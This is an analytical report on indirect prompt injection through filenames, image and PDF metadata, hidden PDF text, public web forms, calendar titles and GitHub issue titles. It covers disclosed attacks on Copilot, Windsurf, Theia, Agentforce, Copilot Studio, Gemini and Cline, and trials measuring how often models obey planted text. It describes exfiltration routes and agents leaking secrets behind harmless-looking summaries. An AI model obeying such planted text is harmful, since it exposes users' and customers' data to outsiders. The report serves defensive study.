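Each advisory covers one version of one product with one model, so neither shows how a current version would respond. But the Copilot result lasted for some months, since Tenable reproduced it in September with a more recent version and again on 20 October.

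### The dispute over Workspace Trust

Microsoft decided not to fix the Copilot behaviour. It told Tenable on 3 October that it did not consider this a security vulnerability because the behaviour matched the intended design of Workspace Trust. This VS Code feature asks whether the user trusts a folder. Until the user says yes, the folder stays in Restricted Mode, where Copilot Chat does not run. Windsurf has the same feature and made a similar but milder argument.

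The maintainers of Eclipse Theia, an open-source platform for building code editors, responded differently to a similar report. Piotr Ryciak had found that folder names could influence Theia's AI chat. According to the Eclipse Foundation's original report, *Identified Vulnerabilities in Eclipse Theia AI Features*, the victim only had to copy a malicious project, open it and send a chat message. The chat could then leak data through an image's address, much as in Noma's account of GrafanaGhost. It could also run commands if the project's settings had turned off the usual confirmation.

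The Eclipse Foundation's *Indirect Prompt Injection via Adversarial Workspace File and Directory Names* treats this as a flaw in every version before 1.71.0 and attributes it to the chat's failure to distinguish names from system instructions. OSV's *CVE-2026-44688* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, rates the severity at 8.4, far above Windsurf's 4.6. Both scores assume the same attack difficulty and user involvement, and differ only in how much damage they assume. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-44688 (GCVE-0-2026-44688)* (2026) lists no exploitation of the flaw.

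Theia seems to have rejected Microsoft's view, but its fix was Workspace Trust. The Eclipse Foundation's record links the fix to a code change that EclipseSource's *Eclipse Theia 1.72 Release* (2026) calls "the workspace trust integration". Before that change, the AI chat worked even in folders the user had not trusted. EclipseSource's *Eclipse Theia 1.71 Release* (2026) explains that chat, code completion and other AI commands now stay off until the user grants trust. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-44691*, Theia had already closed part of the command route in version 1.69.0 by requiring trust before a project's own task definitions could run.

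Theia's fix therefore gave it roughly the protection that Microsoft said VS Code already had, but it does little about the cause that the Eclipse Foundation named. Eclipse Theia's *Workspace Trust in the Theia IDE* states that granting trust turns everything back on immediately, and describes no change in how names enter the prompt. A second record for the same fix, the Eclipse Foundation's *Data Exfiltration via Markdown Image Rendering in AI Chat*, makes a narrower claim, stating only that the trust check "mitigates the documented attack chain".

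The best argument for Microsoft's position is that a malicious project can do harm without an assistant. Daniel Imms, a VS Code developer, made this point in an online discussion in early 2026, which Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) reported. A code editor runs programs from the folder to provide features such as testing and autocomplete, so anyone who trusts a malicious folder is already exposed. The argument fits the Copilot test fairly well, because the project contained a hostile script that a person following ordinary set-up instructions might have run by hand.

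The argument is less convincing when a project's maintainers are honest but accept files from other people. Reviewers may check a contributor's code carefully and hardly look at the name of a data file or screenshot. Trust covers the whole folder and lasts until the user withdraws it, so the user isn't asked again when a new file arrives a month later. *Workspace Trust*, Microsoft's guide to the VS Code feature, explains that trusting a parent folder extends trust to every folder inside it. A stranger's project copied into such a folder is therefore trusted from the start.

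The Windsurf case is also harder to dismiss than the Copilot one because the assistant's own tool sent the information, so the leak did not depend on running any of the project's code. Tenable proposed an approval step for that tool, which would have given the user a chance to stop the leak even in a trusted folder.

Users may also grant trust too easily. The discussion with Imms followed a report from the security team Jamf Threat Labs about real attackers who put malicious task files in shared projects. The attackers often presented these projects to victims as part of a job application, and the files ran when the victims opened the project and trusted its authors. These attacks did not use filenames or models, but they depended on the same click to grant trust. One commenter, who had used VS Code for years, could not define Restricted Mode. Imms replied that users were responsible for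 heeding such a prominent warning, and doubted that Microsoft would ever open everything in Restricted Mode.

A few months later, Microsoft made most of this change. Since *Visual Studio Code 1.126* (2026), released on 24 June, new folders open in Restricted Mode by default, and users can grant trust later. Microsoft also removed a button for trusting the parent folder because people could easily press it by mistake. These changes make accidental trust less likely, so Microsoft's case is stronger than it was in October 2025.

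They do not address an objection in Tenable's Windsurf advisory that a coding assistant effectively stops being one if its AI chat is turned off in untrusted folders. People often want an assistant most when a project is unfamiliar. Microsoft advises inspecting the project first, and VS Code's guidance on secure development lists tasks, hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) and MCP server commands as things to check. Filenames belong on that list too, since Microsoft warns that agents could pull any file into the context.

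Microsoft's position is reasonable when the whole project is malicious, and Theia was right to fix a chat that ignored the trust setting. Neither has shown that a model can safely read a filename written by an outsider when the user trusts the folder.

### Text in image tags and text in the picture

Text in an image file may be part of the picture, like the words on a road sign, or stored separately in tags. EXIF is the usual format for camera data, such as the model, date and location, and can also hold a description or the photographer's name. XMP is a more flexible format that editing software uses for titles, captions and keywords in both images and PDFs. Anyone who can edit a file can change either kind of tag.

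A model that accepts images works from the pixels. If it can read text in a picture, it can read an instruction written there, even if the file's metadata tags have been deleted. The tags affect the model only if software copies them into the prompt. For example, a cataloguing tool might add an image's date and caption so that the model can write a better description.

Users generally can't tell whether a product extracts tags, because the upload button looks the same either way. Developers can find out by sending a photo with an unusual caption tag through their product and looking at the prompt it builds. Agents are harder to check because one that can run commands may read the tags on its own, perhaps with ExifTool. That popular program has had a flaw that let a crafted file run commands.

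The public evidence for prompt injection through EXIF or XMP tags is weak. Neither the filename advisories nor the main PDF studies report how a model responded to an instruction placed in such a tag. A disclosed case may exist elsewhere, and the lack of one in these sources is no reason to think the tags are safe.

For now, the concern rests mostly on an analogy with filenames. A caption that software has copied into the prompt is short text written by a stranger, like the filename in the Windsurf test, and there is no obvious reason for a model to treat the two differently. The analogy makes the route plausible, but it doesn't show how many products extract tags or how often an attack would succeed.

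### PDF text that readers cannot see

Researchers have tested PDFs much more thoroughly, but mostly for hidden text on the page rather than metadata. A PDF contains instructions for drawing each page. A program that extracts the text can follow different rules from one that displays the page, so a model may receive words that a person never sees.

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) investigated reports that researchers were hiding instructions in their papers to get better reviews from models. Keuper prepared PDFs with an instruction in ordinary black text, in white text on a white background, or in text too small to notice. The parsing library PyMuPDF and ChatGPT's web service extracted the instruction from all three versions, as did Mistral OCR when given the PDF itself. Gemini's web service extracted only the visible text, as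 did Mistral OCR when given images of the pages, which suggests that Gemini was also reading the pages as images.

Keuper then tested whether the instructions changed the reviews, using 1,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. GPT-5-mini rated 54% of the papers favourably with no instruction, 100% with an instruction to give a good review and 0% with an instruction to give a bad one. Keuper added the instructions after parsing, so the experiment did not test the whole route from hidden text to altered review. The two results together still make that route likely for a reviewer whose parser passes on hidden text.

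*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) describes 25 ways in which the text extracted from a PDF can differ from the visible page. Some involve hidden words, while others change the order of visible words or the letters that a program recovers from a font. Liu and Ming tested all 25 on 16 PDF programs, and each worked on at least one program.

Ten of the programs could both display a page and extract its text. Among these, Adobe Acrobat returned text that differed from its own display in 9 of the 25 cases, the fewest, and Pdfium did so in 22, the most. The other six supply text to other software, including applications built on language models:

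| Text-extraction software | Cases in which it passed on the altered text, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| PyPDF | 20 |
| Docling | 18 |
| PDFMiner | 17 |
| Unstructured | 17 |
| OpenDataLoader | 11 |
| LlamaParse | 10 |

A parser with a low count may still be unsafe. LlamaParse, for example, sometimes returned no usable text, which Liu and Ming count separately from a correct result. OpenDataLoader's filters for hidden text stopped some but not all of the cases they were designed to catch.

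In March 2026, Liu and Ming sent altered documents to seven commercial model services and asked for a summary or the answer to a question. Depending on the service, 12 to 21 of the 25 methods worked at least once in ten tries, and most of those worked at least eight times. No model gave the false claim or answer in 1,260 runs with matching unaltered documents. Results differed between services mainly because of the software that prepared the document, since the same model could receive different text through a company's website and through its programming interface.

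The planted text in these tests was always a false statement or answer. The models repeated this information, which a human reader could not have seen, and that is harmful in a summary of a contract, for example. The study did not test whether the models would also have obeyed an instruction in the same place.

Reading images of the pages avoids many of these problems because the model then sees roughly what a person sees. But it takes more computation, and Liu and Ming found that one commercial website did not consistently protect its users this way. Choosing between images and text also affects what a filter can check. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) argue in *CrackedPDFs* that converting a PDF to plain text before filtering removes the evidence that some of the text was invisible, such as its colour, size and position. The log template that turned a visitor's header into ordinary words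 removed useful evidence in a similar way.

### What the PDF tests say about metadata fields

None of this research shows which parsers pass on a PDF's title, author, subject or keywords. Like a web page's meta tags, these fields describe the document, and few readers look at them. Keuper put all the test text on the page. Thienpreecha and Subramanian list instructions in metadata as a possible attack but exclude it from their benchmark. Liu and Ming left out anything that did not affect how a program draws or extracts page text. They mention metadata among the carriers that earlier document attacks used, so other researchers have at least considered it.

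The closest thing to a metadata field in these tests is the replacement text that a PDF can attach to a passage, mainly for people who use screen readers. This text describes the passage and does not appear on the page. Five of the ten programs that both display and extract text returned it, but none of the six text-extraction programs did. Whether it reaches the model therefore depends on the parser, even though the PDF standard defines it as a source of text.

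Whether the title and author fields reach the prompt probably depends even more on the surrounding application. Parsing libraries usually return these fields separately from the page text, and the developer or a framework determines what happens to them. With LlamaIndex's default settings, for instance, any title that a loading program stores as metadata goes into the prompt. This would happen even if the parser removed all hidden text from the pages, or if the application read the pages as images and stored the title separately. Testing a document assistant therefore requires checking the prompt as well as the parser's output.

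## What has been shown with web forms, invitations and tickets?

Web forms bring strangers' text to sales and support staff, who may never open a server log or a project folder. Between September 2025 and September 2026, security companies disclosed four attacks in which a form entry made a company's AI agent give away customer data. Other researchers got similar results with the titles of calendar events and software tickets, and one of the ticket cases seems to have led to a real break-in.

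### How a form entry becomes a company record

Many companies keep their contacts and deals in a customer relationship management (CRM) database, such as the one Salesforce sells. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature connects this database to a form on a company's public website. When a visitor submits the form, Salesforce creates a "lead", a record of a possible customer. The visitor needs no account and can't read the database.

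If an employee later asks an agent to review the lead, the software fetches the record and copies its fields into the prompt. The agent can usually read other records too, because a question about one customer often needs information about others. This puts text from a stranger, who could only add one record, into the prompt of a model that can read thousands.

The delay makes the text's origin harder to see. After a few weeks, a lead from the website looks much like one that a salesperson typed in after a phone call. An employee may also add notes to the field the visitor filled in, so that it contains text from both people.

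### ForcedLeak

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with CRM data. On 28 July 2025, Noma Security told Salesforce that an outsider could use Agentforce to steal sales leads. Noma published its report on 25 September, and Nytro (2025) reposted it in full on a security forum in *ForcedLeak*.

Noma first compared the fields on the Web-to-Lead form. The form allowed 40 characters for a first name or a company and 80 for a last name or an email address, which Noma judged too few. The Description field allowed 42,000, so Noma put its instructions there. It then acted as an employee asking Agentforce about the lead. The agent looked up the email addresses of other leads and put them into the web address of an image in its response. The request for that image sent the email addresses to Noma's server, much as in Noma's later account of Grafana.

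The employee's request in this test was unusually helpful to the attacker. The employee asked the agent to check the lead, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. Noma had written the planted text partly as questions, so the agent was doing roughly what the employee had asked when it answered them. Even a model that never obeyed instructions in a record might therefore have answered. Nobody had authorised the agent to use other customers' details in the answer, but it had no rule against doing so.

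Salesforce's content security policy, which lists the sites a page may load images from, should have blocked the image request. But the list still included a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had expired. Noma bought the domain for $5 and says the data could not have left without it. The planted text caused the theft, which also depended on an ordinary failure to keep the list up to date.

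Noma gives the flaw a severity of 9.4 out of 10. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the first score was 9.1. Noma's report describes its own test but no theft by anyone else.

Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and introduced Trusted URLs, a check that stops Agentforce from sending output to addresses that are not on an approved list. The check took effect on 8 September 2025, before Noma published. Administrators had to add any outside sites that their agents needed, and TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* notes that each addition applies to the company's whole Salesforce system, including parts unrelated to agents. The fix blocked the route that Noma had used to send output, but visitors could still write 42,000 characters into a field that the agent read.

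### PipeLeak and the email exit

On 15 April 2026 Capsule Security, a start-up that sells protection for agents, disclosed a second attack on Agentforce, called PipeLeak. As before, the attack began with a public lead form and an employee asked the agent to process the lead, but this time the agent sent the data by email. Trusted URLs did not prevent this because sending email was one of the actions the company had given the agent.

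CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that the agent collected many leads at once, so one form entry could expose much of the database. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that the tests reached no limit on how much data the agent would send. According to the VentureBeat article, reproduced in diyhaven858's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), the employee saw no sign that any data had been sent out.

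Salesforce accepted that the planted text could influence the agent but described the sending of data out by email as "configuration-specific". It said customers could already make an agent ask a person before acting. Paz replied: "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent." Later that day, according to Claw Times, Salesforce told VentureBeat that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents would now ask for confirmation before sending email by default.

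Salesforce's *Security Advisories* records that the summer before, in August 2025, the company began requiring confirmation for ten named actions to reduce the risk of prompt injection. These include cancelling an order, changing a customer's contact details and resetting a password, but none of the ten names refers to sending email. Salesforce also advised customers to require confirmation for sensitive actions they had built themselves. It is unclear whether the new default for email covers these custom actions, since Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks* says they can send email without confirmation unless the operator turns confirmation on.

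Both companies have a point. Capsule is right that an optional setting did little for customers who had left it off, and Salesforce effectively conceded this by changing the default. But Paz objects to approving every operation, and Salesforce now requires approval for only some. An employee who glances at an outgoing email before approving it is likely to notice a stranger's address and a long list of customers. Approval would have done less against ForcedLeak, which sent the data out in the address of an image.

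### SalesBleed and the limits of a URL check

In September 2026 another company, Zenity, showed that data could also get past Trusted URLs. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes Zenity's attack, SalesBleed, which also began with a Web-to-Lead form. The agent looked up company names and deal sizes, and the data left through DNS, the system computers use to find the server behind a domain name. Zenity reported the flaw in June, and Salesforce finished repairing its URL check on 18 August.

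Zenity's description of the attack as "zero-click" is loose, like Noma's claim that GrafanaGhost needed no user interaction. Antipov (2026) reports in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the planted text stayed in Salesforce until an employee asked the agent to process the record. This condition is easily met, because processing new leads is the agent's job.

Outsiders' text entered Agentforce through the same form three times in about a year, and data left through a different channel each time. Each of Salesforce's fixes addressed the outgoing channel. That is a reasonable priority, since a company can't stop taking enquiries from the public, but the fixes have to cover every way an agent can communicate. Zenity argues that any agent is at risk if it reads records submitted by outsiders, can query private data and displays links or images.

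### ShareLeak

Capsule disclosed a similar attack, called ShareLeak, on the same day as PipeLeak. It targeted Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, through a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists inside an organisation. An outsider wrote in a public comment field, and Capsule found that the software joined the comment to the agent's own instructions in the prompt without cleaning it first. The agent then looked up customer data in other SharePoint lists and emailed it to the researchers through Outlook.

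Two of Microsoft's defences failed in the test. A safety mechanism flagged the request as suspicious, but the data still leaked. Data loss prevention software did not react because the system treated an email sent through Outlook as an authorised operation. As with PipeLeak, the agent leaked the data through a tool it was supposed to use.

Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026. A week later, Microsoft's entry appeared in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-21520. The official description, reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), states only that an attacker without an account could view sensitive information over a network, and doesn't mention forms or prompts. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists Microsoft's severity score of 7.5, an official fix and no known exploitation.

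Details of the patch are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft now separates form text from instructions, limits what the agent can send, or does something else. CSO Online reports that Microsoft made the change on its own systems and that customers did not have to do anything. Claw Times says the patch did not fully prevent the data from leaving, apparently based on the headline of the VentureBeat article. The article itself describes data leaving "anyway" after the safety mechanism flagged the request during Capsule's testing. It does not describe a test of the patched product.

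Microsoft listed ShareLeak as a vulnerability, but three months earlier it had refused to do the same for filenames in Copilot Chat, arguing that users had chosen to trust the folder. That argument doesn't apply to a comment on a public form, because nobody at the company running the form chose to trust the person who wrote the comment.

### Titles of calendar events

A calendar invitation works much like a form. Anyone who knows a person's email address can send one, and it may appear in the calendar before that person accepts it. When the person asks an assistant what is on today, the assistant has to read the event titles to answer.

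Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, put instructions for Google's Gemini assistants in the titles of invitations. The user then asked Gemini about upcoming events. In the demonstrations, Gemini deleted events, started a video call and operated home devices, including lights, windows and a boiler. The study covers 14 attack scenarios and also considers emails and shared documents as ways to deliver instructions.

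The study is often cited for its 73% figure, the share of analysed threats that the researchers rated as a high or critical risk. The figure does not measure how often attacks succeeded. The researchers reported the threats to Google in February 2025, and Google responded with several measures, including confirmation for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and software that looks for planted instructions. After these changes, the researchers lowered their ratings to between very low and medium.

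Instructions in a calendar invitation's title affect more people than those in a CRM entry, since anyone with a calendar can receive an invitation. But users can read the title when they look at their calendar, while a 42,000-character description in a customer record is much easier to overlook.

### Titles of issues and pull requests

Software projects track their work in tickets. On GitHub, an "issue" reports a bug or asks for a feature, and a "pull request" proposes a change to the code. In most public projects anyone with a free account can open either one. Some projects now run an agent automatically on each new ticket to sort it, answer it or review the code, so a stranger's text can reach the agent without an employee asking it to do anything.

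The best-documented case concerns Cline, an open-source coding assistant. *Clinejection* (2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, describes how the Cline project ran Anthropic's Claude on each new issue. The workflow's template placed the issue's title directly in the prompt, and Claude could run commands. Khan showed on a copy of the project that a title could lead Claude to run an outsider's code. An attacker could then reach the credentials that the project used to publish new versions.

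Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026, got no answer, and published on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within hours. On 17 February someone used a stolen publishing credential to release a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, the assistant from the log tests, on users' computers. Users downloaded this version roughly 4,000 times in the eight or so hours it was available. Cline has confirmed the unauthorised release, but the link to the issue title comes from Khan's account, which says another person found his test and used the method on Cline itself.

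This makes it different from the other cases described so far, which all come from researchers' tests. The added program was legitimate, and the damage seems to have been small. But the same access would have allowed the intruder to send harmful software to everyone who updated during those hours.

Pull requests have the same weakness. In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan reported that a pull request's title could make Claude Code Security Review, an automated reviewer from Anthropic, reveal credentials. Both tools read the title because it describes the ticket. Agentjacking exploited a similar expectation about error reports.

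### Form entries and form labels

All of the form attacks above use entries, which visitors write and the company's agent reads. A label is the text beside a box that describes what to enter, such as "Company" or "Email". The page's owner writes the labels, so a company's agent has little reason to distrust those on the company's own forms.

The site's owner is an outsider to a visitor's browser agent, which has to read the form's labels to know what to enter in each field. A hostile owner could use a label to request information the form does not need or to give the agent an instruction unrelated to the form.

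Attacks through form labels have been shown experimentally, but none of the disclosed attacks on Salesforce or Microsoft products involves labels, and neither does any well-documented flaw in a commercial browser agent. In *EIA*, Liao, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2024) added invisible fields to copies of real websites and placed persuasive text in the fields' descriptions, including the hidden labels provided for screen readers. They tested a web agent on 177 steps that involved personal details. In the most successful version of the attack, the agent typed the requested detail into the wrong field 70% of the time.

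That experiment assumes an attacker who can change the page, either as its owner or after breaking into it. Such an attacker could already collect whatever the user enters. The added risk is that the agent gives away details that the visible form has no fields for, by entering them in a field the user cannot see on the screen.

### Would length limits and field types have helped?

Developers can restrict what a field accepts without knowing anything about language models. A length limit cuts off long text. Limiting a field to a date, a number or a menu choice goes further, because the field then can't hold a sentence. The server has to enforce these rules, since a visitor can send data without using the form on the page.

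| Case | Field | Shorter limit | Stricter type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Description, 42,000 characters | Only a very short one | A menu would have worked, at the cost of free enquiries |
| PipeLeak | Free text on a lead form | Unknown, as accounts give no length for the text | The same as for ForcedLeak |
| SalesBleed | Web-to-Lead entry | Unknown | The same as for ForcedLeak |
| ShareLeak | Comment | Unknown | Not without removing the comment field |
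| Gemini invitations | Event title | Probably, for the wording used | No, since people have to name their events |
| Cline | Issue title | No, GitHub already limits titles to 256 characters | No, since a title has to describe the problem |

The 42,000-character limit drew a lot of attention in coverage of ForcedLeak, but the text Noma published is only about 400 characters long. A limit of 1,000 would have looked strict and still let that text through. A limit of 80 would have blocked it, but would also have prevented most customers from explaining what they wanted.

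Even very short fields may not be safe. Noma called the name and company fields too limited for an attack but published no test of them. In the Cline case, a title was enough because the agent could fetch and run code from elsewhere. In Tenable's tests, a filename only had to point to longer instructions inside the file. How much text an attacker needs depends on what else the agent can reach, and a short instruction can do much less if the agent can read only that one record.

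Restricting the agent to certain field types is more dependable where the task allows it. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) notes that the PipeLeak form accepted arbitrary text from people who had not signed in. A company could leave that text for its staff to read and give the agent only the fields with fixed answers, such as country, product and company size. The agent could still sort leads and send them to the right salesperson, but it could not answer a customer's question, which was the task in Noma's test. Companies that bought the agent for that purpose would have to let it read the free text.

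## How often do models obey such text, and how common is it?

Researchers usually publish an attack because it worked, so the cases so far show that models can obey text in metadata fields but not how often they do. Measuring the rate requires repeated trials that also count the failures. Several groups ran such trials in 2026, and the attacks' success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the task and what counted as success. It is harder to measure how often people plant such text outside a laboratory. A large study of the web is a start, but it covers text that site owners publish, not text that visitors leave in logs.

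### Commands in cloud logs

*LogJack* measures whether a debugging agent will run a command planted in a log. Its creator, the independent researcher Harsh Shah, wrote 42 entries and stored them in real Amazon cloud services among ordinary log text. Ten were harmless, and the other 32 contained a planted instruction, such as to widen an account's permissions, send data out or run a stranger's program.

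In April 2026 Shah gave each entry five times to each of eight models, for a total of 160 trials with planted instructions per model. The models could read the logs and request commands, but the test software caught every dangerous command before it ran. Shah repeated the trials with three versions of the agent's instructions. The ordinary version said the agent could investigate and fix problems. A cautious version told it to report its findings and carry out no fixes, and a more forceful one told it to carry out any fix it identified.

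The main measure is how often the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. A wider measure counts any dangerous command, including those the model came up with itself. Except for the last column, these results are for the ordinary instructions:

| Model | Requested the planted command | Requested any dangerous command | Requested a dangerous command after a harmless entry | Requested the planted command when told not to act |
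|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Telling the model not to act helped a great deal. Seven of the eight models then requested the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials, though the eighth, Llama, still did so in 30%. No model requested a dangerous command after a harmless entry. However, a team that wants its agent to repair faults can't use this instruction.

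Llama requested a dangerous command in 22 of 50 trials with harmless log entries. Some of these entries described faults that someone had already fixed and included the commands used, so Llama may have been repeating old repairs. Its 86.2% rate with hostile entries therefore probably reflects a general tendency to run commands it finds in logs, as well as a weakness to attack. Claude Opus 4.6 requested dangerous commands slightly more often after harmless entries than after hostile ones, so its 15.6% rate with hostile entries is poor evidence that the planted text made it more dangerous overall.

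Claude Sonnet 4.6 never requested the planted command, but it requested some other dangerous command in 19.4% of the hostile trials and in none of the trials with harmless entries. The planted text may have led it to request a risky repair of its own. The comparison is rough, though, because the harmless entries described different faults.

Models sometimes noticed an attack and still requested a dangerous command. Sonnet flagged the planted text in 115 of its 160 trials and Opus in 128, but both requested dangerous commands in some trials. Gemini once removed the suspicious part of a planted command and then requested the rest.

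One person wrote all the entries, and the software identified dangerous commands by matching patterns that Shah had not validated. The agents could also request any command, so these results are an upper bound on the damage for agents with narrower tools.

### Why 0 out of 160 does not mean never

Sonnet's score of zero still allows for some risk. Suppose that its true chance of obeying in any one trial is p. The chance that it resists 160 times in a row is then (1 − p)¹⁶⁰. A common way to set an upper limit is to find the value of p at which such a run would happen only 2.5% of the time:

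(1 − p)¹⁶⁰ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/160) ≈ 0.023

A model that obeys 2.3% of the time would still score zero in about one in 40 such experiments. *LogJack* also gives 2.3% as the upper limit. At that rate, an agent that read 1,000 hostile entries would run the planted command about 23 times.

This calculation treats the 160 trials as independent, but they are five repeats of each of 32 entries. If Sonnet always responded to a given entry in the same way, the repeats would add no information, and the limit would rise to about 11%, based on 32 trials instead of 160. The right limit is probably between the original figure and 11%.

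A model that resists commands planted in cloud logs may still obey text on a web page. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of results from one of Anthropic's system cards (safety reports that developers publish with new models), includes a test of agents that use a web browser. Without added safeguards, Sonnet 4.6 failed in 55% of the test cases and Opus 4.6 failed in 80%.

### What the filters caught

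Shah also passed the entries through four filters meant to detect prompt injection. Google's Model Armor flagged none of the 32 hostile entries. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one, as did an open-source filter from ProtectAI, which also flagged a harmless entry. Amazon's Bedrock filter doesn't inspect the results of tool calls, so it couldn't flag any of the entries.

The filters did flag the same instructions when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log. Shah's explanation is that developers train filters on blunter attacks, and that genuine log text makes a planted command look like routine maintenance. This weakness is serious because a planted command in a real log will always have log text around it. Checking the commands the agent requested worked better, because dangerous commands often contain recognisable patterns, but it was still only partly effective.

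Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, which replied that its reward programme did not cover ways of bypassing its safety filters, however serious.

### When the model writes a report

Many log assistants only write reports, so they can't run a planted command. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents LogInject, a test set for these assistants with 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 are hostile. Each attack was meant to hide an attacker's activity, create a false alarm, extract information or take over the model's output. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three commercial models, with a maximum of 88.2%.

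The researchers then combined input filters, stricter instructions and checks on the output. These defences reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, leaving a success rate of 8.4%. Those figures imply a starting rate of nearly 88%, so the defence test probably had a different baseline from the 83.4% average. Someone who can add text to a log a hundred times could still expect several successes against a system with all three defences.

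These rates can't be compared directly with the *LogJack* results. A LogInject attack can succeed by making an analysis wrong, for example by leaving out an intruder's activity. In LogJack's main measure, an attack succeeds only if the model requests a particular command verbatim. The models and the planted text also differ, so the higher LogInject average doesn't show that the models it tested are weaker.

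Pandey and Bhujang show how much the task matters even when the model stays the same. They tested GPT-4o-mini on records of attacks, with planted text in fields such as user agents, web addresses and attempted usernames. Each combination of task, text and defence used 120 hostile records. With their plainest template and one style of planted text, the success rates were:

| Task | What counted as success | Rate |
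|---|---|---|
| Labelling each record | The model labelled an attack harmless | 17% |
| Recommending a response | The model recommended no action or discouraged escalation | 39% |
| Writing a summary | The summary left out the attack, played it down or judged it harmless | 96% |

The misleading summaries almost never explicitly labelled the attack harmless. Most left it out or played it down, so a monitor that searched only for false labels would have missed nearly all of them. This is a particular problem for log assistants, since summarising is one of their most common uses.

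The same study also shows how quickly older results go out of date. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, based on earlier research, predicted that a blunt order to ignore previous instructions would make the model mislabel 92% of attacks, but GPT-4o-mini mislabelled none. Text that falsely claimed to come from someone in authority succeeded in 68% of cases.

### A source name, a page title and a meta tag

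Two experiments tested short descriptive fields more directly. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) built a program that tracks German electricity demand and decides how to adjust generation. A language model then explained each decision to the operator in one sentence. In one part of the experiment, the attacker controlled only a text field naming the source of each demand reading. An outsider might gain control of such a field by registering as a data supplier.

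The researchers tested five kinds of planted text on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model. All three models revealed information from elsewhere in the prompt, such as assumptions about the grid's capacity. Gemini also obeyed three of the other four kinds, Claude obeyed one and GPT-4o obeyed none.

These differences between models mean little, because the paper lists only one trial for each combination and some results differ between its table and chart. The experiment shows that text in a source name can steer a model, but its results can't be used to estimate how often this happens. A strict field type should work well here, because a system with known data suppliers could accept only names from a fixed list. Raval and colleagues suggested something similar but did not test it.

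The other experiment, from *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), used far more trials. It studied assistants that automatically fetch a preview of any link a user mentions. The preview includes the page's title and its meta description, a summary in the page's code that readers don't normally see. In each trial, a user asked the assistant to summarize a page that contained a planted instruction to send a secret from the model's prompt to an outside server.

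Lan and colleagues put the text in the title, the meta description, the body of the page or the words of a link. In the simplest version of the attack, the model leaked the secret in 29 of 30 trials with the meta description and in all 30 with each of the other placements, so it hardly distinguished between the page's metadata and its main content. More complicated instructions worked less often. Across all 480 trials, the model contacted the researchers' server in 423, or 88%. It never did so in 120 trials with clean pages.

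In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary shown to the user looked harmless, so a person or program that checked only the summary would have found no sign of a leak.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up favoured the attacker. They used one small model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, gave it almost no safety instructions and placed the secret directly in its prompt. Real assistants should do better, but how much better depends on the defence. Attacks through the page body still succeeded in 20 of 30 trials after the researchers added a warning not to follow instructions from web pages. Putting tags around the page's text made no difference. Limiting outgoing requests to approved sites stopped every leak, even though the model tried to send the secret each time. The researchers also proposed marking web text as untrusted and tracking it through the agent, but did not build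 this.

### What newer models do

Most of the models in these experiments are old, so the results are a poor guide to the best current models. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. Even Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has successors. The results still matter for companies that run older or smaller models, which are often cheaper to use on large volumes of logs.

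OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's automated tests, up from 96.23%. About one attack in 480 succeeded, compared with one in 27 before. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker and uses related software for these tests, so the score may partly reflect practice on similar attacks.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, provided an outside check using 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker still has a reasonable chance of succeeding after a few tries.

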